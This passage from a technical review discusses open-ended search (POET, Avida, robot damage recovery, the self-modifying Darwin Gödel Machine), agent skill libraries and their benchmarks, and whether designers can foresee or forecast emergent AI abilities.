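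Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that EQU could build on. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a fair answer for biology, but it leaves open who will think of the simpler functions in an engineering problem. In Avida, people chose all eight and set their rewards. The experiment also doesn't support ignoring objectives, because every population that evolved EQU was earning rewards along the way. It more closely resembles the partial credit that helped a language model learn to recognise colour sequences, although Avida gave credit for solving different problems rather than for getting part of the same one right.

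### Walkers that move between obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, left the choice of intermediate problems to the program. Each problem in POET is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs or rough ground, and each course has its own walker. POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then keeps doing three things:

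1. *It makes new courses.* When a walker does well enough, POET randomly alters copies of its course. It drops the copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
2. *It trains each walker* on that walker's own course.
3. *It attempts transfers.* At intervals, POET tries the other walkers on each course. If the best of them beats the course's own walker, a copy of it takes over.

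In the third step, POET replaces the weights of a course's current walker with those of the best visitor if the visitor scores higher on that course. About half of these attempted replacements succeeded.

In POET, a walker on a flat course learned to move along in a kneeling position, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, POET made a new course with small stumps and gave it a copy of this walker, which often stumbled there. Over several hundred more iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET put it back on the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and kept improving. Practice on flat ground had not led the original walker to stand, even though standing worked better there. Given 3,000 iterations, the standing gait scored 349 and the kneeling one 309.

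Wang and colleagues tested whether the hard courses required such detours by training new walkers directly on some of those courses with the same learning algorithm. A walker passes if it reaches the end with at least 230 points. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 among high stumps. A walker loses 100 points if it falls, so the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles.

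The researchers also tried training walkers more gradually, starting each one on flat ground and moving it through steadily harder versions of the target course. This often worked for targets at the lowest of three difficulty levels, but not at the two higher levels.

Both comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved rather than a hard course chosen independently for both methods. The gradual training also received only as many training steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out the steps used to train all the other walkers that POET tried as replacements.

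Switching off the transfers gives a cleaner test, because both versions then make their own courses. Without transfers, POET solved no course at the highest difficulty level in three runs, whereas with them it solved at least one in each of three runs. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later variant of the method also did poorly without transfers, and did poorly when it transferred walkers at random. So the benefit came from picking suitable walkers. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for video games that also produced levels direct optimisation could not solve.

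### A six-legged robot that lost a leg

POET's walkers helped one another in simulation. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used stored solutions to help a real robot recover from damage that nobody had simulated.

Before the robot went into use, a program simulated an undamaged copy of it and searched for fast ways to walk. The program sorted gaits by how much of the time each of the six feet spent on the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for each pattern. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with an expected speed. A gait that barely used the left front leg could stay in the map even if it was slow, because the program compared it only with gaits that used the legs in much the same way.

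The researchers then damaged the real robot. It had no means of diagnosing what was wrong, but it could measure how fast it moved. It tried a gait that the map rated highly, compared the result with the expected speed, and adjusted its expectations for that gait and for similar ones. If $P(x)$ is the speed that the map gives for gait $x$, the revised estimate is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,\bigl[f(x_i) - P(x_i)\bigr]$$

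where $f(x_i)$ is the measured speed of a gait the robot has tried, and the weight $c_i(x)$ depends on how closely $x$ resembles it. If a gait that relies on a broken leg turns out to be slow, the estimates for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too, and the robot soon turns to a different part of the map. It stops when it has tried a gait that is at least 90 per cent as fast as the best remaining estimate.

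The robot took less than two minutes to find a working gait for each of five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs. The method needs at least one stored gait that still works after the damage, because the robot chooses among stored gaits and does not invent new ones.

One place in the map was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. According to the collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, the team thought such a gait was impossible, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

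### An archive of programs that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Real systems can't produce such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

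Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The model's weights never change. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from the archive. The agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system favours agents that score well and have few offspring. In simplified form, an agent with score $s$ and $n$ offspring has a chance of selection proportional to

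$$\frac{s}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 30 per cent and has no offspring is six times as likely to be picked as one that scores 40 per cent and has seven. Every agent always has some chance of being picked.

The original agent solved 20 per cent of the problems that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and select the best.

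A version without the archive did worse on both benchmarks. It always modified its latest working version, even when an earlier one was better, so one bad change made later progress harder. This makes it a weak comparison, and a program that always went back to its best version would be a harder test of whether the archive is necessary. The ancestry of the winning SWE-bench agent provides some further evidence, since it includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both, though it might have found another route.

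Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents under conditions that had played no part in the search:

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements carried over to other models and other programming problems. This is useful, but it is a much smaller step than going from kneeling to jumping, because all the tests involve the same kind of work.

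SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark used in these experiments, has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed". Faulty tests would lower the scores of both the original and the evolved agents, so they are unlikely to explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. However, better tools may have helped the model reproduce solutions it had already seen. The gains on Polyglot are more trustworthy because it is less well known and less likely to be in the training data.

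In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and the agents could not change them. Its successors guide the search in other ways. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and has improved in more than one domain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for whole *clades*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This applies the stepping-stone argument, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

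### The price of keeping everything

An archive needs little storage. When Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in roughly the same number of trials as before. Filling an archive takes a lot of computation, because so many candidates have to be produced and tested. One run of POET took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and ran up large fees for the use of language models. Nasir and colleagues needed 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours for each run, so they ran every method only twice, and with so few runs luck can easily decide which method looks better.

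Whether an archive is worth the computation depends on how many problems it will serve. The map for the six-legged robot took millions of simulated trials, but a robot's makers need only one map per design and can use it for many kinds of damage. Most of an archive is wasted on someone who has a single problem and an objective that guides the search towards a solution.

A harder problem for the stepping-stone argument is that somebody has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley tried several definitions in the hard maze:

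| What novelty search compared | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot's final position | 39 of 40 runs succeeded |
| Its position at up to 200 moments along the way | No significant loss |
| Which of 16 large squares it finished in | Succeeded, but took about three times as many trials |
| Its final distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs succeeded |

The amount of detail made surprisingly little difference. The last definition failed more often because it treats two robots as the same if they finish equally far from the goal, even on opposite sides of the maze. A robot that has found the start of the right route can therefore count as the same as one in a dead end, so the search may discard it.

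A sensible definition of novelty can still fail in some environments. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always do something new by driving to another spot in the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about mazes. Goal-directed search also did poorly, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

The designers of these systems therefore still needed some foresight. Lehman and Stanley had to know that position in the maze was what mattered, though not which positions would turn out to be useful. This is easier than identifying the stepping stones in advance, but it may still be hard when nobody understands the problem yet.

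The original POET had the same difficulty. It judged how unusual a course was from a fixed list of settings, such as the roughness of the ground, so it could look only for variety in those settings. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Nasir and colleagues explain that the enhanced version compares courses by how well a range of walkers do on them, so courses that suit different walkers count as different. The designers no longer have to list the features that matter, though they still decide what a course can contain and what a walker must do to pass it.

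## Agents that save what they learn from one task to the next

In POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate search program decides which solutions to keep. A language-model agent can instead keep its own records while its weights stay fixed. After a task, it reviews what happened and writes down a lesson or procedure, which it looks up when a later task seems similar. Developers call a saved procedure a *skill* and a collection of them a *skill library*.

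A saved skill can help with a task that nobody planned for only if the agent finds it at the right moment and can apply it to the new situation. The skill must also contain something the model could not have worked out without it.

### From a failed grasp to a saved procedure

RoboSkill, which Xie, Chen and colleagues describe in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), lets a general-purpose model control a robot arm by writing code. One task is to move a packet of cream cheese into a basket:

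1. The agent tries to grasp the cheese and fails.
2. It reviews the attempt and concludes that it does not know how high the table is.
3. The depth camera gives an uncertain answer, so the agent lowers the gripper until it touches something and gets a height of about 0.446 metres.
4. It uses this figure in its next attempt.
5. At the end of the task, it saves a package containing written advice, the code it ran, and a record of what failed.

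Before a later task, the agent reads short descriptions of the saved packages and picks up to three. The figure of 0.446 metres is useful only at that table, but a program for measuring a table by touch should work at others.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into instructions, supporting resources such as scripts or templates, and conditions for using it. The instructions may also explain how to tell when the task is done. Such a skill resembles an option as Sutton and colleagues defined it, except that people can read the skill.

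Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft in 2023, is an early example. It kept its successful attempts and used them to build skills in executable code. Zhou and colleagues see this selection as a form of quality control.

Agents can also learn from their failures. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on office software tasks with a memory method called ReasoningBank. The agent completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks with no memory, about 34 per cent with notes drawn either only from successes or only from failures, and 36.9 per cent with the full method.

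Finding the right note is a search problem. XSkill, a system for tasks that involve images, handles it in three steps, as Jiang, Su and colleagues explain in *XSKILL* (2026). A model first splits the new task into smaller needs, such as dealing with a dark image or comparing shapes. It then turns each need $g$ and each stored note $e$ into a list of numbers, $v_g$ and $v_e$, that represents its meaning. For each need, it retrieves up to three notes that satisfy

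$$\cos(v_g, v_e) > \tau_{\min}$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and $\tau_{\min}$ is a minimum similarity. Finally, the model rewrites the notes for the task. General advice to correct an image's orientation might become an instruction to turn this upside-down photograph before looking for objects in it.

### Which feedback improves a skill

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, compared ways for a model to write skills, using 100 variants of 20 tasks, including filling in court forms and checking software for known vulnerabilities. The researchers chose tasks that an agent rarely completed without instructions but could complete with instructions written by people. A model wrote skills for each task after seeing one variant, and a fixed agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on all the variants. The researchers repeated this with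 six different models writing the skills.

| How the skills were written | Skills that the agent used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | 10.2% |
| By a model, in one pass | 71.0% | 30.4% |
| By a model that tried the task and revised its skills once | 66.9% | 31.1% |
| By a model that could question a teacher after failures | 60.2% | 27.5% |
| By a model following a set procedure with automatic checks | 84.5% | 27.3% |
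| By people | 87.7% | 74.5% |

The model-written rows are averages over the six writers. The best single result was 38.8 per cent, from skills that Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one pass. This closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the scores with no skills and with human-written skills.

Zhong and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills for three office tasks over several rounds. When it relied on its own reviews, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Accuracy rose steadily through the fourth round when the model could question a teacher, which had access to skills written by people and gave hints without revealing them. The researchers conclude that outside feedback gives a model something new to learn from, while repeated self-review makes it drift.

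The averages in the table do not support such a general conclusion, since self-review did slightly better than the teacher. The models reviewing their own work revised it only once in that comparison, so they may have stopped before the drift began. But that does not explain why the teacher helped so little, even though models could question it after two failed attempts. Across all 20 tasks, even Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in one pass (38.8 per cent) than with a teacher (34.8 per cent). The evidence for outside feedback therefore comes mainly from one model and three tasks.

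Frequent use was a poor guide to quality. The agent used skills from the set procedure most, yet they had the lowest average success rate. The contrast was sharpest for skills written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent used 83 per cent of the skills Haiku wrote by the set procedure and succeeded 17 per cent of the time. It used 49 per cent of those written with a teacher and succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

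An agent decides whether to use a skill before it knows whether the advice is complete. On average, the model-written skills covered about 40 per cent of the key points, compared with 93 per cent for the skills written by people. An agent can also follow a clear but incomplete procedure in place of a better plan. On the two tasks in the file-handling and command-running category, all four methods led to lower average success than using no skills.

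### Practice on small household jobs

An agent may be able to combine what it saved from simple tasks to do a longer one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EmbodiedCLBench* with 168 basic and 100 advanced tasks in a simulated home. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, involves two interactions with objects. An advanced task involves four, taken from two to four categories of basic task. At each step the agent sees a picture and chooses from a list of actions, some of which are impossible at that moment. It can take up to three more steps than the shortest solution.

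Agents with no practice completed 3 to 12 per cent of the advanced tasks. Agents that first worked through two related basic tasks for each advanced one, and kept either the full record of that work or only a short written summary, completed 16 to 52 per cent. Neither form of memory was consistently better. One agent completed 52 per cent with the full record and 26 per cent with the summary, while another completed 16 per cent with the full record and 34 per cent with the summary.

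With experience, agents chose invalid actions 13 to 20 per cent less often and the best action more often. They also took slightly more detours, though these were possible to carry out. When Huang and colleagues allowed no spare steps, one agent completed none of the advanced tasks without practice, 7 per cent with a summary of its practice and 15 per cent with the full record.

Practising on one basic task raised the success rate from 8–10 per cent to 28–40 per cent. Results then fluctuated, with no further improvement, as the number of practice tasks increased to six. Huang and colleagues think current agents don't extract enough new information from each additional example.

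The design of the simulator suggests another explanation. Every interaction takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up. An agent could learn from one example that it must approach and look at an object before handling it, and apply this rule to every other task. This would explain both the drop in invalid actions and the lack of further gains. The agent would then have learned more about how the simulator works than about how to combine household skills. Practice on unrelated basic tasks would help separate the two explanations, because it would teach the same rule without the relevant skills.

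### Skills that work for another task or another model

RoboSkill tests reuse more directly. Xie and colleagues paired ten simulated manipulation tasks and gave the agent a skill learned on one task in each pair when it attempted the other. For example, the agent might have to put two moka pots on a stove using a skill learned on a task with one pot.

| Model | First-attempt success without a skill | With a skill from the other task | Average time without a skill | With a skill from the other task |
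|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 44% | 86 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 56% | 77 minutes | 44 minutes |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs, so the fall for Opus is a difference of only two runs. The times include failed runs, so an agent that gives up early lowers the average without working faster. The result for Sol is the clearer sign of transfer because both measures improved.

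Skills built by one model also helped another. On six easy tasks with a real robot arm, Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials without saved skills and in 21 of 30 with skills that GPT-6 Astra had built. Sol had failed to press a button in all five trials without saved skills, but did so every time with Astra's skill. Astra's skills came from the same tasks, so Sol was reusing another model's experience rather than adapting it to a new task.

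The code in a skill mattered a great deal for Sol. In simulation, Sol succeeded on its first attempt 27.5 per cent of the time with no skill and 67.5 per cent of the time with a skill learned on the same task. When Xie and colleagues removed the code and left only the written advice, the rate fell to 15 per cent, so Sol apparently did worse with advice it had to turn into actions itself than with no advice. Without the code, the other three models succeeded on their first attempt about as often as before, but all took longer. Almost none of the model-written skills in SkillLearnBench included scripts, whereas a third of those written by people did.

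In XSkill, agents answered questions about images using web search and programs they wrote. Jiang and colleagues built up notes with Gemini 3 Flash and gave them to two other models, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, whose average success rates rose by 2.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Notes from one set of image-handling tasks also improved results on another set, and the same was true for search tasks. In both cases, the tools and the broad type of work stayed the same.

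### What the model could have done without its notes

If an agent does better with a library than without one, the improvement may not come from experience. In SkillLearnBench, models wrote skills in one pass, without trying the task first, and those skills raised the success rate from 10.2 to 30.4 per cent. Letting the models try the task and revise their skills added less than one percentage point. Nearly all the benefit of the revised skills could therefore have come from what the models already knew.

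Sonnet 4.6 wrote the procedures, or skills, that it used, and its success rate still rose from 10.2 to 38.8 per cent. Writing a procedure beforehand apparently led the model to use knowledge that it otherwise left unused. This may not happen in general. Zhong and colleagues note that skills written in one pass gave no average benefit on an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench. They adapted 17 of its tasks and kept only versions that an agent usually failed without a skill, which left more room for improvement.

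The XSkill experiments separate the contributions of the model, its tools and its notes more cleanly:

| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools and stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 23.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.1% | 33.6% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, with notes from Gemini 3 Flash | 13.9% | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| o4-mini, with notes from Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 19.6% | 23.7% |

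For Gemini 3 Flash, tools added 11.5 percentage points and notes added another 6.7. The difference between the first and last columns includes both gains, so it is more than twice the effect of experience alone.

Notes seem to have let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve some tasks that it could not solve with tools alone. It solved 41.0 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts with tools, and 45.9 per cent with both tools and notes. With more attempts, however, it might have solved the extra tasks without notes, in which case the notes may only have made it succeed more regularly at tasks it could already do sometimes.

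The model that wrote the notes also had the correct answers to the practice tasks, so it could identify which attempts had gone wrong and why. An agent doing real tasks rarely has such answers, so its notes may be less reliable.

### How a growing library goes wrong

Agents can get worse at old tasks even when their weights do not change. Ke and colleagues added tools, skills and specialist agents in stages, and measured how well an agent adapted to newly introduced tasks (*forward transfer*) and how its performance on earlier tasks changed (*backward transfer*). They reported relative losses on earlier tasks of 12.1 per cent as tools accumulated, 13.8 per cent for skills and 46.4 per cent for specialist agents. A fall in the success rate from 40 to 36 per cent, for example, would be a relative loss of 10 per cent. The agents still had everything they needed for the earlier tasks, but they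 had more to choose from.

A large library did not always do harm. Agents completed 18.9 per cent of the office tasks whether they had the whole skill library or only the skills relevant to each task. However, the agents based on GPT-5 used almost none of the skills available, so the library had little chance to distract them.

The two kinds of transfer can also conflict. In one set of tests, GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's standing instructions in response to feedback, improved performance on earlier tasks by 14.9 per cent but reduced it on later ones by 4.0 per cent.

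Ke and colleagues also argue that a large library dilutes learning, because the agent spends its practice on skills it does not need. They compared three ways of practising with GEPA, all followed by a test with the full library:

| Skills available during practice | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library that grew in stages | 24.1% | 61.0 | 4.1 hours |
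| Only those relevant to each task | 23.0% | 63.1 | 2.9 hours |
| The full library from the start | 23.0% | 59.8 | 7.5 hours |

Practice with only the relevant skills was faster and led to a higher score, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. The evidence for dilution is therefore stronger for time than for results. In another comparison, an agent that learned from all its experience together completed 23.6 per cent of tasks, slightly more than the 22.1 per cent it completed when it learned in stages.

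Other problems concern what the agent retrieves and what it writes:

- *Irrelevant skills.* In RoboSkill, Sol succeeded on its first attempt in 67.5 per cent of runs with one skill from the same task, but only 52.5 per cent when it could add skills from other tasks. The other three models improved, so the extra material was not useless in itself.
- *Lessons that are too specific or too general.* A procedure may fit only the case that produced it. In SkillLearnBench, though, skills worked about as well on new variants as on the one the writer had seen. Excessive generality seems to have been the greater danger. On the office tasks, skills that Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one pass had a success rate of 57 per cent when it had seen one variant and 23 per cent when it had seen three. It wrote broader skills with less of the detail that made them useful.
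- *Errors that carry forward.* A model that revises a flawed skill without outside information may build on the flaw. Zhou and colleagues also warn that weak search can retrieve unsuitable procedures, and that a skill may stop working when software it relies on changes.

Even successful practice may not improve a skill. After one update to its RoboSkill library, Opus finished 86 per cent of the simulated tasks within 30 minutes, but after a second update it finished only 74 per cent.

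### Keeping a library while changing the weights

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, trained a model by reinforcement learning to choose, use and write skills. On household tasks described in text, it succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the best method that used reward training without a library. The system saves a skill only if the attempt succeeded, and updates the estimated usefulness of each skill it retrieves by

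$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha r$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. The update applies to every skill the search returned, although the agent used only one of them. A poor skill that often turns up beside a good one can therefore gain a good reputation.

When the library reaches 5,000 skills, the system removes the one with the lowest value of $U(s)\log n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it. Since $\log 1 = 0$, a skill chosen only once scores zero even if it worked perfectly, so the rule favours proven skills over new ones.

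Changing the weights also brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting. A library preserves the text of an old skill, but later training could make the network worse at carrying it out. The high scores of Shi and colleagues do not show how serious this risk is, because they trained their model on a mixed pool of household tasks and tested it on the same six types. A test of forgetting would train the model on one type, then on others, and then test it again on the first.

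### How much of this is unforeseen

Developers who give an agent a skill library expect the agent to improve, but they do not specify what it will write there. In most of these experiments, researchers therefore foresaw the kind of benefit without specifying the lessons. They also planned the opportunities for reuse. Huang and colleagues built each advanced task from elements of basic ones, and Xie and colleagues chose which tasks to pair.

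When RoboSkill let the agents choose their own skills, some chose extra ones. For the task of putting a book in the rear slot of a desk caddy, a fixed rule used for comparison offered only the skill learned on that task. Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 added a skill for putting a bowl in a drawer, and Opus added one for putting groceries in a basket. Nobody had specified these choices, but the record shows only which skill packages the agents selected, not whether they used anything from the extra ones.

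XSkill, RoboSkill and the three benchmarks all used tasks that researchers had chosen, even in the trials on real robots. Evidence from agents in everyday use would be more telling, because customers make requests that no researcher has planned. Zhou and colleagues list five platforms for sharing agent skills, the largest with more than 700,000 skills. This is evidence that many people publish procedures, but not that agents have used them for jobs the agents' developers had not provided for.

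To document a case from ordinary use well, someone would need the original request, a list of intended uses written before that request, and a copy of the agent's library from before it began the task. They would also have to repeat the task several times without the library. In SkillLearnBench, instructions that models wrote before gaining any experience worked almost as well as those they revised afterwards, so success with a library is weak evidence that the agent learned from its earlier work.

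## How far designers can foresee such behaviour, and what the law asks of them

How well developers can foresee what an agent will learn to do depends on what they are trying to predict, and three predictions are easy to confuse:

- *That* new abilities will appear. Developers who give an agent a skill library already predict this.
- *Which* abilities will appear. The team behind hide-and-seek expected its agents to build forts but did not expect them to ride on boxes.
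- *When* an ability will appear, measured in training steps, computing power or calendar time.

Evidence for one of these predictions may be of little use in judging the others. A developer who sees scores rise steadily, for instance, has good reason to expect further progress but learns nothing about abilities that nobody has tested.

### Outputs that stay novel but can be learned from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system produce a series of outputs, such as designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. After seeing the first $t$ outputs, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

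$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition means that, whatever the observer knows now, there is always a later output that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more outputs always makes any given future output easier to predict. An invented system with $\ell(t,T) = T - t$ meets both:

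| Outputs seen so far | Error on output 4 | Error on output 5 | Error on output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow from left to right, which is novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which is learnability.

This solves a problem with Sigaud and colleagues' definition, which an agent could satisfy by counting to ever larger numbers. An observer can soon predict every later number exactly, so the agent fails the novelty condition. A television showing random static fails it too, because once the observer knows how the static varies, it becomes no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each change may be novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

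As in the earlier definition, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended to expert players, who learned from its moves while it kept finding strategies that beat them. An oracle that already knew the best way to play would never find those strategies novel. An average player might find them novel but eventually be unable to learn from them.

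### Whether designers can foresee an open-ended system

The definition of open-endedness seems to imply that designers cannot foresee everything a system will do if it is open-ended to them. Designers are observers too, so some of the system's later outputs must always be harder for them to predict than the ones before.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is little more than the novelty condition applied to designers, and it is weaker than it sounds. The condition requires only that errors keep growing, so they could rise from 1 per cent towards 2 per cent and never reach it. It also allows accurate short-term forecasts. If $\ell(t,T) = (T-t)/t$, the system meets both conditions, but the error on the next output is $1/t$, which falls from 1 after the first output to 0.01 after the hundredth. Designers who kept watching such a system could predict its next output almost perfectly, although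 its distant future would remain hard to predict.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) goes further, calling these systems "intrinsically unpredictable". It argues that outputs resemble earlier ones less as novelty accumulates, so nobody can assess at the start whether later outputs will be safe. This is a fair objection to a single safety review before release, but it is less persuasive against repeated reviews, because learnability means that designers' forecasts improve as they watch the system.

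The same paper contrasts open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where people can at least infer from a fixed reward that high-scoring behaviour is more likely than low-scoring behaviour. The hide-and-seek agents had a fixed reward too. People could use it to predict that the seekers would try to see the hiders, but it did not help them predict that the seekers would do so from the top of a moving box.

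How well designers can foresee behaviour also depends on what they try to predict. In the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the observer chooses how to measure error, provided the choice does not depend on knowledge of the system. The makers of a delivery robot might always be surprised by which objects it uses to hold doors open. But if its motors cannot push with a force of more than 50 newtons, they can predict that it will never exceed that force, however inventive it becomes. Such limits only help with dangers that somebody has thought of, and a limit on force would not stop the robot from wedging a fire door open.

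A system that is not open-ended can still surprise its makers. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, DeepMind's agent for XLand, stopped producing much new behaviour after about a month of training, because its world and its network were too limited. They also argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended to an observer who can model that text. No human designer can do that, so designers can take little reassurance from this. A system that does keep inventing may still have weaknesses. Researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat Go programs modelled on AlphaZero.

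Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) identified a further difficulty in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Designers influence the results of an open-ended search only indirectly, by changing its rules. Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results. To do this well, a system would need a good idea of what its users expect.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

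Researchers have studied the timing of new abilities most closely in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their criterion for tasks that a model learns from a few examples in its prompt: performance stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above it. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast emergent abilities.

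Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires ten digits in a row, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy on each digit | Score if all ten must be right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
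| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost no progress until accuracy reached 70 per cent and then a steep climb, even though the left-hand column shows progress throughout.

The jump still matters, because a customer who needs a correct account number gains nothing from eight correct digits out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues offered a way to foresee the change by choosing a measure that starts to change earlier.

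Scoring may not explain every jump in ability. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) discusses the scoring explanation alongside work by Du and colleagues, who found real jumps linked to a model's *loss*, the error it makes when predicting text. In their account, an ability appears once the loss falls below a certain level. The two explanations could apply to different tasks, and both give forecasters a quantity to track.

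### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier signs

Developers already use small experiments to plan large ones, a practice that *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes as ubiquitous. For example, a company might test several mixtures of training data on small models before paying to train a large one. The paper rates benchmarks for this purpose by their signal-to-noise ratio, since a small difference between models means little if chance alone can shift the scores by as much.

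OpenAI made a well-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. It predicted results on a set of programming problems by fitting the curve

$$-\text{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in $C$. After a thousandfold increase it will be 0.25, which means that a typical pass rate has risen from about 14 to 78 per cent. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems can get worse as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly. A company can therefore forecast the average well and still not know which problems the new model will solve.

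Other methods are meant to give earlier warning. Researchers have fine-tuned small models on a task so that the ability appears at a smaller scale, then estimated the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning. Another method predicts a model's loss on one set of data from its loss on another. It has worked for models trained with up to about 20 times the computing power of those used to fit it.

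Training after the first stage makes these forecasts harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models built with similar computing power can perform very differently, because later training may bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. The paper therefore estimates an upper range for what models can achieve with a given amount of computing power, rather than a single expected score. The upper range is often more useful for safety, but it covers only the benchmarks included.

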